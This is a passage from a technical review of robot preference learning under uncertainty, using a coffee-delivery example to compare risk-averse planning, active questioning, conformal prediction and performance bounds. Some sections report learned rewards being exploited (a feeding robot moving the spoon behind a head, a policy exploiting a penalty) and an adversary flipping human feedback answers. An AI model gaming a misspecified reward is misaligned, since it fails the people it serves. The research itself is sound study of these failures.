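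By varying λ, BROIL traces a frontier of average reward against CVaR, which shows how much CVaR improves for each unit of average reward lost. With the normal posterior from the earlier examples, a robot that always crosses the laptop has an average reward of 1 and a CVaR of −1.06. If it takes the laptop route on five of every nine trips and the table route on the rest, its average reward is 0.96 and its CVaR is −0.51. For the detour, both are 0.5. Splitting the trips therefore gains about 12 units of CVaR per unit of average reward lost, while moving from the split to the detour gains only about 2.2. A designer who wants at least four units of CVaR per unit of average reward would stop near the split. The frontier is calculated from the robot's posterior, so it will be wrong if the posterior is wrong.

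Letting the user choose λ makes little sense for preference uncertainty, because the robot could ask about the laptop directly. Users are better able to choose how many mistakes or interruptions they will tolerate.

### Recent attempts to reduce excess caution

Some recent work tries to make robots cautious only where caution matters. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) studies *safety critics*, networks that predict how much harm will follow an action. A conservative critic is designed to overestimate this harm. If it does so everywhere, the policy has trouble distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones and stops improving.

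Their critic adds more pessimism where its predictions are less certain, and doubles the added pessimism for actions with above-average predicted harm. It measures uncertainty about an action by estimating how much a small change to that action's example would change the network's parameters. It also adjusts its predictions for the most uncertain actions towards those for similar actions with more certain predictions. The table shows average reward (higher is better) and average cost (lower is better) per episode in simulation.

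| Task | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
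| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues claim about 40% fewer safety violations, which roughly matches the drop on CarButton1 compared with having no critic. Compared with the conservative critic on the same task, their new critic earned 16% more reward but had 8% higher cost. It beat the conservative critic on both measures for the robot arm, CarGoal2 and CarButton2, although the standard deviations are often larger than the differences. The robots also received a cost signal for dangerous actions during training, which a robot carrying coffee over a laptop gets only if the user complains.

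Tests outside simulation are rare. Triest and colleagues drove a real vehicle, but it learned from only one expert's driving, and the test counted collisions and interventions, not whether a passenger liked the ride. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 14 people rated how risky the robot's paths looked, but the robot had not learned those people's preferences. There seems to be no published study in which people teach a physical robot, then use both a cautious and a risk-neutral version of it and report which they prefer. We therefore don't know how much actual users lose when a robot is cautious.

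### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be key to dealing with the pot of gold. In the coffee example, with weights of +1 or −1, suppose the robot asks how the user feels about coffee above the laptop. If they like it, the robot takes X and earns 2. If they dislike it, a risk-neutral robot takes Y, over the table, which averages 0.9. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the average reward from 1 to 1.45. The robot should ask if the inconvenience to the user amounts to less than 0.45 in reward, or less than 45 if the answer will guide a hundred deliveries.

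A follow-up question about the table is only useful if the user dislikes coffee above the laptop. In that case, the answer lets the robot take Y for 1.9 if the table is welcome and the detour for 0.5 if it isn't. This raises the average from 0.9 to 1.2. If the user likes coffee above the laptop, X earns 2, and knowing about the table can't improve on that.

| What the robot has asked about | Risk-neutral robot: average | Maximin robot: average | Maximin robot: worst case |
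|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laptop | 1.45 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Laptop and table | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A pure maximin robot would assign no value to these answers, because in its worst case the user dislikes coffee above both objects, and the robot takes the same detour it would have taken without asking. But the first question benefits its user more than it benefits the risk-neutral robot's user, raising the average by 0.75 instead of 0.45. After both questions, caution no longer lowers the average.

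A robot that can both hedge and ask should therefore not judge its questions by the worst case alone. Even a small weight on average reward gives it a reason to ask. With CVaR at α = 0.95 and λ no higher than 0.5, asking the laptop question improves the robot's objective by 0.75λ, so a robot with λ = 0.2 would ask if the penalty for asking were at most 0.15. Regret also gives the robot a reason to ask because it includes missed opportunities. Across the four combinations of weights, asking reduces the lowest achievable worst-case regret from 1.5 to 0.6.

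Being able to ask also makes uncertainty matter to a risk-neutral robot. If the possible laptop weights are +s and −s, asking is worth s/2 − 0.05 for any s above 0.1. At s = 10, asking is worth 4.95, although the robot would take X in both cases if it couldn't ask.

Mistaken answers reduce the value of a question. If the user's answer is right 90% of the time, the risk-neutral robot gains 0.35 instead of 0.45, and at 55% it gains nothing. A maximin robot that keeps every hypothesis with nonzero probability would gain nothing even at 99%, because the answer could still be wrong and the robot would still take the detour.

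The robot also needs somewhere safe to wait for the answer. A coffee robot can stop in the doorway, but a car can't safely stop on a slip road, so it has to ask its questions before the trip. It still has to hedge on anything it didn't ask about.

### Choosing what to ask about

Losey and O'Malley let the robot choose the environment in which the user will correct it. The robot can vary its starting position, and if the user corrects it in a virtual room, it can also move the laptop. For each candidate environment, the robot calculates what the covariance P would be after one correction. It then picks the environment where P has the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

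Suppose the laptop weight has a variance of 0.01 and the table weight a variance of 1, and a correction near either object has H = 1 and a noise variance of 1. A correction near the laptop leaves the norm at about 1, while one near the table halves it, so the robot starts near the table. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, a robot that was equally unsure about both objects chose to start between them, and one that was less sure about the table started closer to it. After teaching, the robot instead avoids whatever it is still unsure about.

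Reducing the covariance is not always useful. For example, a plant might be in a room where the robot never delivers coffee, and the plant's weight might have a variance of 4. If the robot chose questions to reduce the covariance, it would ask about the plant first, even though the answer would never change its path.

In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) instead choose questions by their effect on performance. The robot samples reward hypotheses from its posterior and plans a policy for the most probable one. For each possible starting situation, it calculates how much that policy would lose under each hypothesis compared with the best policy for that hypothesis. It then finds the 0.95 value at risk, the level that the loss has a 95% chance of not exceeding. The robot asks for help in the situation where this level is highest, updates its posterior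 and repeats until the level is below a chosen threshold everywhere.

In the coffee example, a robot that plans to take X loses 1.9 if the user dislikes coffee above the laptop but likes it above the table. There is a 25% chance of this, so the value at risk is 1.9. Once the user has answered the question about the laptop, the robot can take X or Y and lose at most 0.6. If its threshold were 0.7, it would then stop asking and never ask about the plant.

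The user can answer by demonstrating the right action, or by watching the robot and marking which parts of its behaviour were good or bad. In small grid worlds with 48 features, the new method reduced losses faster with demonstrations than choosing situations at random did. With marked behaviour, an older method based on information gain learned more per question, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the new method. In a grid with only a few informative situations, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the new method to bring the worst loss close to zero.

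Brown and colleagues also taught a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. Asking about the riskiest of 50 random table layouts led to smaller placement errors than asking about a random one, and the value at risk stayed above the actual worst error. They used synthetic demonstrations so that they could run the experiment 100 times. They then checked the learned weights on a real robot, but this doesn't test whether people answer the questions well.

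A stopping threshold in units of reward is hard to choose, so they suggest dividing the loss by the best achievable reward and stopping at, for example, 5% or 1%. That percentage depends on where the reward's zero point is set. For a user who dislikes coffee above both objects, taking Y instead of Z loses 0.6 when the best achievable reward is 0.5, which is a 120% loss. If every reward were 10 higher, the same mistake would be a 5.7% loss.

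Liampas combines questions with cautious planning in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot collects several environments it has encountered into a batch and proposes a small set of reward functions. A simulated human then picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in each environment. The robot updates its posterior after each answer, carries it over to the next batch, and acts cautiously between updates.

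An earlier method that asked all its questions about a single environment came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. With batches, the robot identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the number and size of the batches. When each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen, it needed about 40 answers.

The cautious robot took very safe routes while it was unsure of the reward function, and earned much less true reward than a risk-neutral one. The gap closed abruptly once the answers had settled the reward function, much as the loss from caution disappears after two questions in the coffee example. But the simulated human knew the true reward. Liampas expects real people to find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights, and suggests showing them the resulting paths instead.

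UBP2, a planner by Nabail and colleagues, seeks out uncertain behaviour while it can still get comparisons. It asks for comparisons between motions that it expects to be good but whose reward it is unsure of. The robot therefore investigates unfamiliar things that might be valuable instead of avoiding them. Averaged over training on ten simulated manipulation tasks, UBP2 succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a version without the uncertainty bonuses or this way of choosing questions.

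The choice of questions seems to matter more than the bonus for reward uncertainty. The average success rate was still 75.5% without that bonus in the planner, but dropped to 69.3% without the method's way of choosing questions. Each reduced version was run only five times per task, and results on some tasks varied a lot between runs. The method also has the robot try uncertain motions before asking about them. That does no harm in simulation, but a physical robot that tries a new route over the laptop may upset the user before they can compare that route with another.

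### Asking at a calibrated rate

A robot instructed in ordinary language often has no posterior over preference weights that it could use to calculate the value of a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which decides when to ask by using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate.

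A language model first lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. To find out how far to trust these scores, the designers collect a few hundred scenarios with known correct answers. For each scenario, they record 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. For a success target of 85% and 400 scenarios, they sort these numbers and take the 341st smallest. If that number is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. It acts if only one option is left and otherwise asks the user to choose.

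For example, if the model gives 0.45 to the laptop route, 0.3 to the table route and 0.15 to the detour, the robot asks whether the user prefers the laptop or the table. A user who wants the detour has to stop the robot, which counts as a failure. The method guarantees that the correct option is in the set in at least 85% of new scenarios. In practice, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular scenarios they collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option at any step.

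The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the old ones, the user answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It doesn't require accurate confidence scores. When Ren and colleagues used a model biased towards certain answer letters, the robot still met its target but asked for help more often.

In one test, a physical arm sorted toy food according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked healthy food. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method adds options until their total confidence reaches a set level, which Ren and colleagues adjusted so that both methods planned equally well. They ran 50 trials with each method.

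| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Total confidence | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the user questions nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials, which a real user might find tiresome. In a second test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of KnowNo's plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because of arm failures, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

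*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses that gap. The robot draws several possible motions from its policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then judges which outcomes match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction again produces a set. The robot acts if the set contains a single motion and asks a question if it contains several options. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and learns from what they do. The calibration is also meant to keep every suitable motion in the set, so that the robot doesn't guess what an ambiguous instruction meant.

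Yuan and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot, and report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods without calibration. Separating questions from requests to guide the arm saves effort, because answering a question is much easier than guiding the arm.

Other work aims to reduce unnecessary questions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes one method that improves the language model's reasoning before calibration and another that trains the model to produce smaller sets. Its own method uses complete runs of the task to calibrate the threshold for asking an expert, because an uncertain early movement can affect everything that follows.

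Calibrated asking controls how often the robot is wrong but not how serious its mistakes are. A robot using KnowNo asks whenever two options are plausible, even if the user would barely notice the difference, and it treats bringing the wrong mug as the same kind of failure as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity. Because the success rate is an average over scenarios, it also doesn't guarantee the same reliability for each person. In the office of 20, a robot could meet a 95% target while getting every delivery wrong for the one colleague who hates coffee above their laptop.

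## When the true preference lies outside the robot's model

The robot can represent the preference of the colleague who hates coffee above their laptop. But suppose another colleague doesn't care about the route and wants the cup kept upright, and none of the robot's features records tilt. The argument that caution can fail this person has five steps.

1. Maximin, minimax regret and CVaR all judge a path by its reward under the robot's hypotheses.
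2. Every hypothesis calculates that reward from the same features, so two paths with equal features get equal rewards under all of them.
3. Feedback moves probability from one hypothesis to another but never adds a new one. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the robot cannot conclude that all its hypotheses are wrong.
4. A person who corrects something that has no feature usually changes some of the known features too, and the robot treats this as evidence about those.
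5. Many learning methods become more certain with every correction, whatever it was about.

The robot can therefore grow confident in the wrong weights, which leaves a cautious rule little uncertainty to respond to.

In the coffee example, suppose the robot can take the detour Z with the cup upright, giving features (0.5, 0, 0), or slightly faster with the cup tilted, giving features (0.55, 0, 0). The robot has no feature for tilt and is certain that progress has a weight of 1, so tilting gains 0.05 under every hypothesis. It therefore chooses the tilted cup under all three rules, however cautious their settings. If the user's weight for tilt is −1, the tilted detour is worth −0.45 to them and the upright one 0.5. In the simpler Lavaland tests, by contrast, the robot had a feature for lava and was unsure only of its weight.

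The robot can also have all the right features but a wrong model of how people give feedback. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises two theoretical results on this. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer from a person's behaviour both their reward function and how they act on it. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that methods assuming the wrong model of behaviour almost always learn the wrong reward.

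Some of these errors are mild. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the robot misjudges only how randomly the user acts, the effect is to rescale the reward, which doesn't change how the paths rank. The user who exaggerates the chance of a spill causes a worse error, because the exaggeration distorts one weight relative to the others.

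### Confidence from contradictory corrections

In Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter, conflicting corrections shrink the covariance just as fast as consistent ones. The content of a correction can affect the covariance only indirectly, by changing the estimate at which the filter computes the slopes in H.

Suppose the user keeps twisting the cup upright near the laptop. Each twist also nudges the arm, half the time towards the laptop and half the time away from it. With a starting variance of 1, H = 1, a noise variance of 1 and no process noise, the nudges cancel out and the estimated laptop weight stays at zero. But its standard deviation falls to 0.45 after four corrections and to 0.23 after 18, even though the user has expressed no opinion about the laptop. Among the original three paths, a maximin robot that considers weights one standard deviation from the mean switches from the detour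 to the laptop route after four corrections. A robot that maximises CVaR switches after 18.

The filter's arithmetic would be right if the designer knew the size of the noise, because noise makes measurements disagree. A designer could check this assumption by comparing the feature differences with the variance the filter predicts for them, H(P + M)Hᵀ + N, which starts at 2 and falls towards 1 in the example. Differences much larger than this variance implies would reveal a problem, but small nudges from twisting a cup would pass the check.

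Losey and O'Malley tested their filter with a simulated user who violated its noise assumption. However, their method assumes that the user and the robot know the same features, so the test did not cover missing features.

### What happens when features are missing or misleading

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied nearly the same problem on a physical arm with seven joints. The robot's only feature was the cup's distance from the table, and a person kept turning the cup upright. A standard update rule wrongly changed the weight on table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Recordings from 12 people showed that corrections about an unknown feature still noticeably changed the known features, as the fourth step of the argument requires.

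A large amount of feedback does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three tasks. The networks' inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. For each task, Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, using three random seeds.

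| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these bad policies higher than the good ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the policy training. In the feeding task, most of the example motions approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance is negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

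*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*: the learned reward depends on something that only happened to accompany good behaviour in the data. Caution might help here, since several networks trained on the same data could score positions behind the head differently. It helped TrashBot, whose posterior contained more than one explanation of the comparisons.

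But caution cannot make up for information that no network receives. In another feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network. The spoon still reached the mouth, but the food had spilled on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. So the robot needed this information to learn what the person wanted, even though it could feed someone without it.

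Inverse reward design has the same weakness. It did worse in Lavaland when its linear rewards had to imitate an engineer's terrain classifier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it cannot be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward, and suggest that it would probably fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour.

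Suppose the target is yellow (1, 1, 0), grass is green (0, 1, 0) and lava is red (1, 0, 0), and the engineer assigns rewards of 1 to the target and −0.2 to grass. A linear reward that fits both must have a green weight of −0.2 and a red weight of 1.2. Every linear hypothesis that fits these rewards therefore gives lava a reward of 1.2, more than the target, so even a maximin robot would prefer the lava.

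### Corrupted answers

In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai study feedback that someone has tampered with. In each of K rounds, the robot is told whether its trajectory was better than a fixed reference. An adversary sees the true answer and can flip it, up to C times in total. The method assumes the designer knows an upper limit on C and that the reward is linear in known features.

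A flipped answer does the most damage where the robot has little other evidence, so Ni and Lai count such comparisons less. They scale each comparison by min(1, χ/u), where u measures how uncertain the robot is about what the comparison tests and χ is a limit set in advance. With χ = 0.1 and u = 0.5, the factor is 0.2. The method also widens its set of plausible weights by Cχ to allow for all the flips.

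A proven bound on the total shortfall in CVaR over chance outcomes contains one term for ordinary noise and another for flipped answers. For the worst 5% of outcomes, the noise term is about 4.5 times as large as for the plain average, and the term for flipped answers is 20 times as large. A robot that focuses on rare bad outcomes is therefore more vulnerable to false answers.

The method was tested in a small simulated problem with 6,000 rounds and 20 flips, using the CVaR of the worst fifth of outcomes. When the robot knew the effects of its actions, its total regret averaged between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that widened the set but weighted all comparisons equally had about twice as much regret.

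Another version ignored the possibility of flips. With 80 flips, or 1.3% of the answers, its set of plausible weights excluded the true weights at some point in all ten runs. A worst-case planner that relied on this set would have lost its guarantee. Yet this version could have lower regret than the two robust ones, because its smaller set made it explore unlikely rewards less. Good test performance is therefore weak evidence that a robot's uncertainty is accurate.

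A limit on the number of flipped answers would not cover the colleague who wants the cup upright. Their answers could depend on tilt in every comparison, so the number of answers that seem wrong under the robot's model would keep growing.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Bobu and colleagues address this problem by having the robot infer β, the user's reliability, together with θ. A high β fits the data when some hypothesis explains the feedback, but when none does, the user seems to act almost at random under every hypothesis, and only a low β fits. They fix the length of θ at 1 so that the robot can compare β across hypotheses. When β is low for every hypothesis, the robot can stop and ask, ignore the input or give it less weight.

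In an experiment, 12 people gave demonstrations to a robot that had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right hypothesis. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, and when people tried to keep the cup away from themselves, β was low for every hypothesis.

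The method failed when the person giving the demonstration started in a different position. Some people who were protecting their body happened to stay clear of the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. This is a serious limitation, because a feature missing from the robot's model will often be correlated with one it includes.

A poorly designed feature can also make a sensible user look unreliable. The robot measured the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best motion by that measure was to lower the cup immediately and keep it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration left the robot uncertain about what they wanted, although all 12 together indicated the right feature.

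For corrections, the robot needs an answer while it is still moving. It compares the user's push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features in the same way:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the gentlest push has a squared effort of 1. A push with a squared effort of 1.5 gives β = 7, while a twist with a squared effort of 11 gives β = 0.35. The robot then scales its update by the probability that the correction was about a known feature. Bobu and colleagues estimated this probability from earlier recordings.

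In a study with 12 new participants, this method had significantly lower regret than the standard update when the correction was about an unknown feature. The two methods did not differ significantly when the feature was known. Participants rated the methods differently on unintended learning, but not on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores twists of the cup avoids learning something false about the table but still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

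### More hypotheses and new features

A designer could give the robot a much wider set of hypotheses, but Bobu and colleagues object that even a complex model may leave something out, and that it can overfit to the latest feedback. A wider set also makes a missing preference harder to detect, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single correction if the robot allows for a little noise. The robot then needs much more, and more varied, feedback to rule out every hypothesis.

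Tien and colleagues' results support this worry. Larger networks did not reliably produce better policies, and irrelevant inputs often made policies worse. In the reaching task, success improved almost steadily as the researchers removed inputs unrelated to the true reward. With those inputs, the network had picked up a slight correlation between joint speed and reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. A designer who adds dozens of features to be sure of including tilt may create similar confusions.

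Adding the right feature can help. In the scratching task, the learned reward still failed with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved drastically once the network received one extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. Tien and colleagues recommend asking people which features matter, and point to 2021 work by Bobu and others on learning new features with human help.

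Adding the missing feature makes a cautious rule protective again, even before the robot learns the feature's weight. If the coffee robot gets a tilt feature whose weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest reward of the tilted detour is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, so maximin keeps the cup upright. But someone has to discover that tilt is the missing feature, and a low β shows only that the robot's current features do not explain the feedback.

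Another idea is to keep the robot close to behaviour it saw while learning the reward. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the training data, but the policies got even worse because the robot exploited the penalty as well.

### Performance bounds before deployment

A designer can also test a finished policy before releasing it. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Brown and Niekum calculate an upper bound on how much worse the policy might perform than the best policy for the user. They start from the same value at risk that Brown and colleagues use to choose questions, and add a margin for sampling error.

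With 59 reward functions drawn independently from the posterior, there is a 95% chance that the largest loss among them is at least the 95th percentile of losses over the posterior. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but cannot correct errors in the posterior itself.

Suppose the robot has become certain that the user dislikes coffee above both objects. The tilted detour is then the best path under every remaining hypothesis, so the bound on its loss is zero. But the colleague who wants the cup upright still loses 0.95 on every trip, because the robot's model doesn't include that preference.

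*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses bounds of this type to decide when a robot has received enough demonstrations. Brown describes this line of work as showing that an AI system can determine with high confidence how many demonstrations it needs, but that confidence is also conditional on the posterior. The main guarantees in this field have the following conditions.

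| Guarantee | What it limits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over sampled rewards | A high percentile of the policy's loss | The posterior is right and the samples represent it |
| Test for enough demonstrations | The same loss, as a signal to stop teaching | The same, with a demonstrator who is noisily rational in the assumed way |
| Pessimistic maximum likelihood | The loss compared with the best policy | The true weights lie in the ellipsoid and the comparisons cover the best policy |
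| Learning from flipped answers | The total shortfall in CVaR during learning | The reward is linear in known features, the answer model is right and the designer knows a limit on the flips |
| Calibrated questions (KnowNo) | How often the right option is missing | New scenarios resemble the old ones and the recorded answers are correct |

Only the last of these works without a model of the user's reward. A user could provide a similar check by watching finished deliveries. If the user watches 59 deliveries, chosen at random from the situations the robot will face, and objects to none, the designer can be 95% confident that the user would object to fewer than 5% of future deliveries. This check covers any problem the user notices, including tilt. But it takes a lot of the user's time and reveals little about rare disasters.

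### Whether reward posteriors are calibrated

A posterior is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, regions assigned a 90% probability of containing the true weights should contain them in about 90% of cases. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which is about language models, treats calibration as a prerequisite for useful pessimism.

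One problem is that training data usually record a choice the same way whether the person is 51% or 99% sure of it. The paper recommends recording these degrees of confidence and training with a measure such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests the calibration of five methods that learn rewards from comparisons. It groups their predictions into ten probability ranges and checks how often the predictions in each range are right. PreferenceEKF, which uses a Kalman filter, and LLMCMC had the lowest calibration error. Because of how the program stored the comparisons, the calibration plots covered only half of the probability scale.

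This is encouraging for Kalman filters, but it tests predicted answers, not whether the posterior contains the true weights. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that it does, since the networks of Tien and colleagues predicted most answers correctly and still produced terrible policies. A coffee robot could also predict a user's answers about routes at exactly the right rate and have no information about tilt.

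Ni and Lai's check on whether the true weights stay in the plausible set is closer to what a cautious robot needs. They could run it because they had chosen the true weights themselves, but researchers cannot directly observe a real user's weights. There seems to be no published test of whether a physical robot's posterior contains its users' preferences as often as it should. Researchers could partly test this by asking users to rate new paths and comparing the ratings with the robot's predicted range, as long as some of the paths differ in ways its features do not record.
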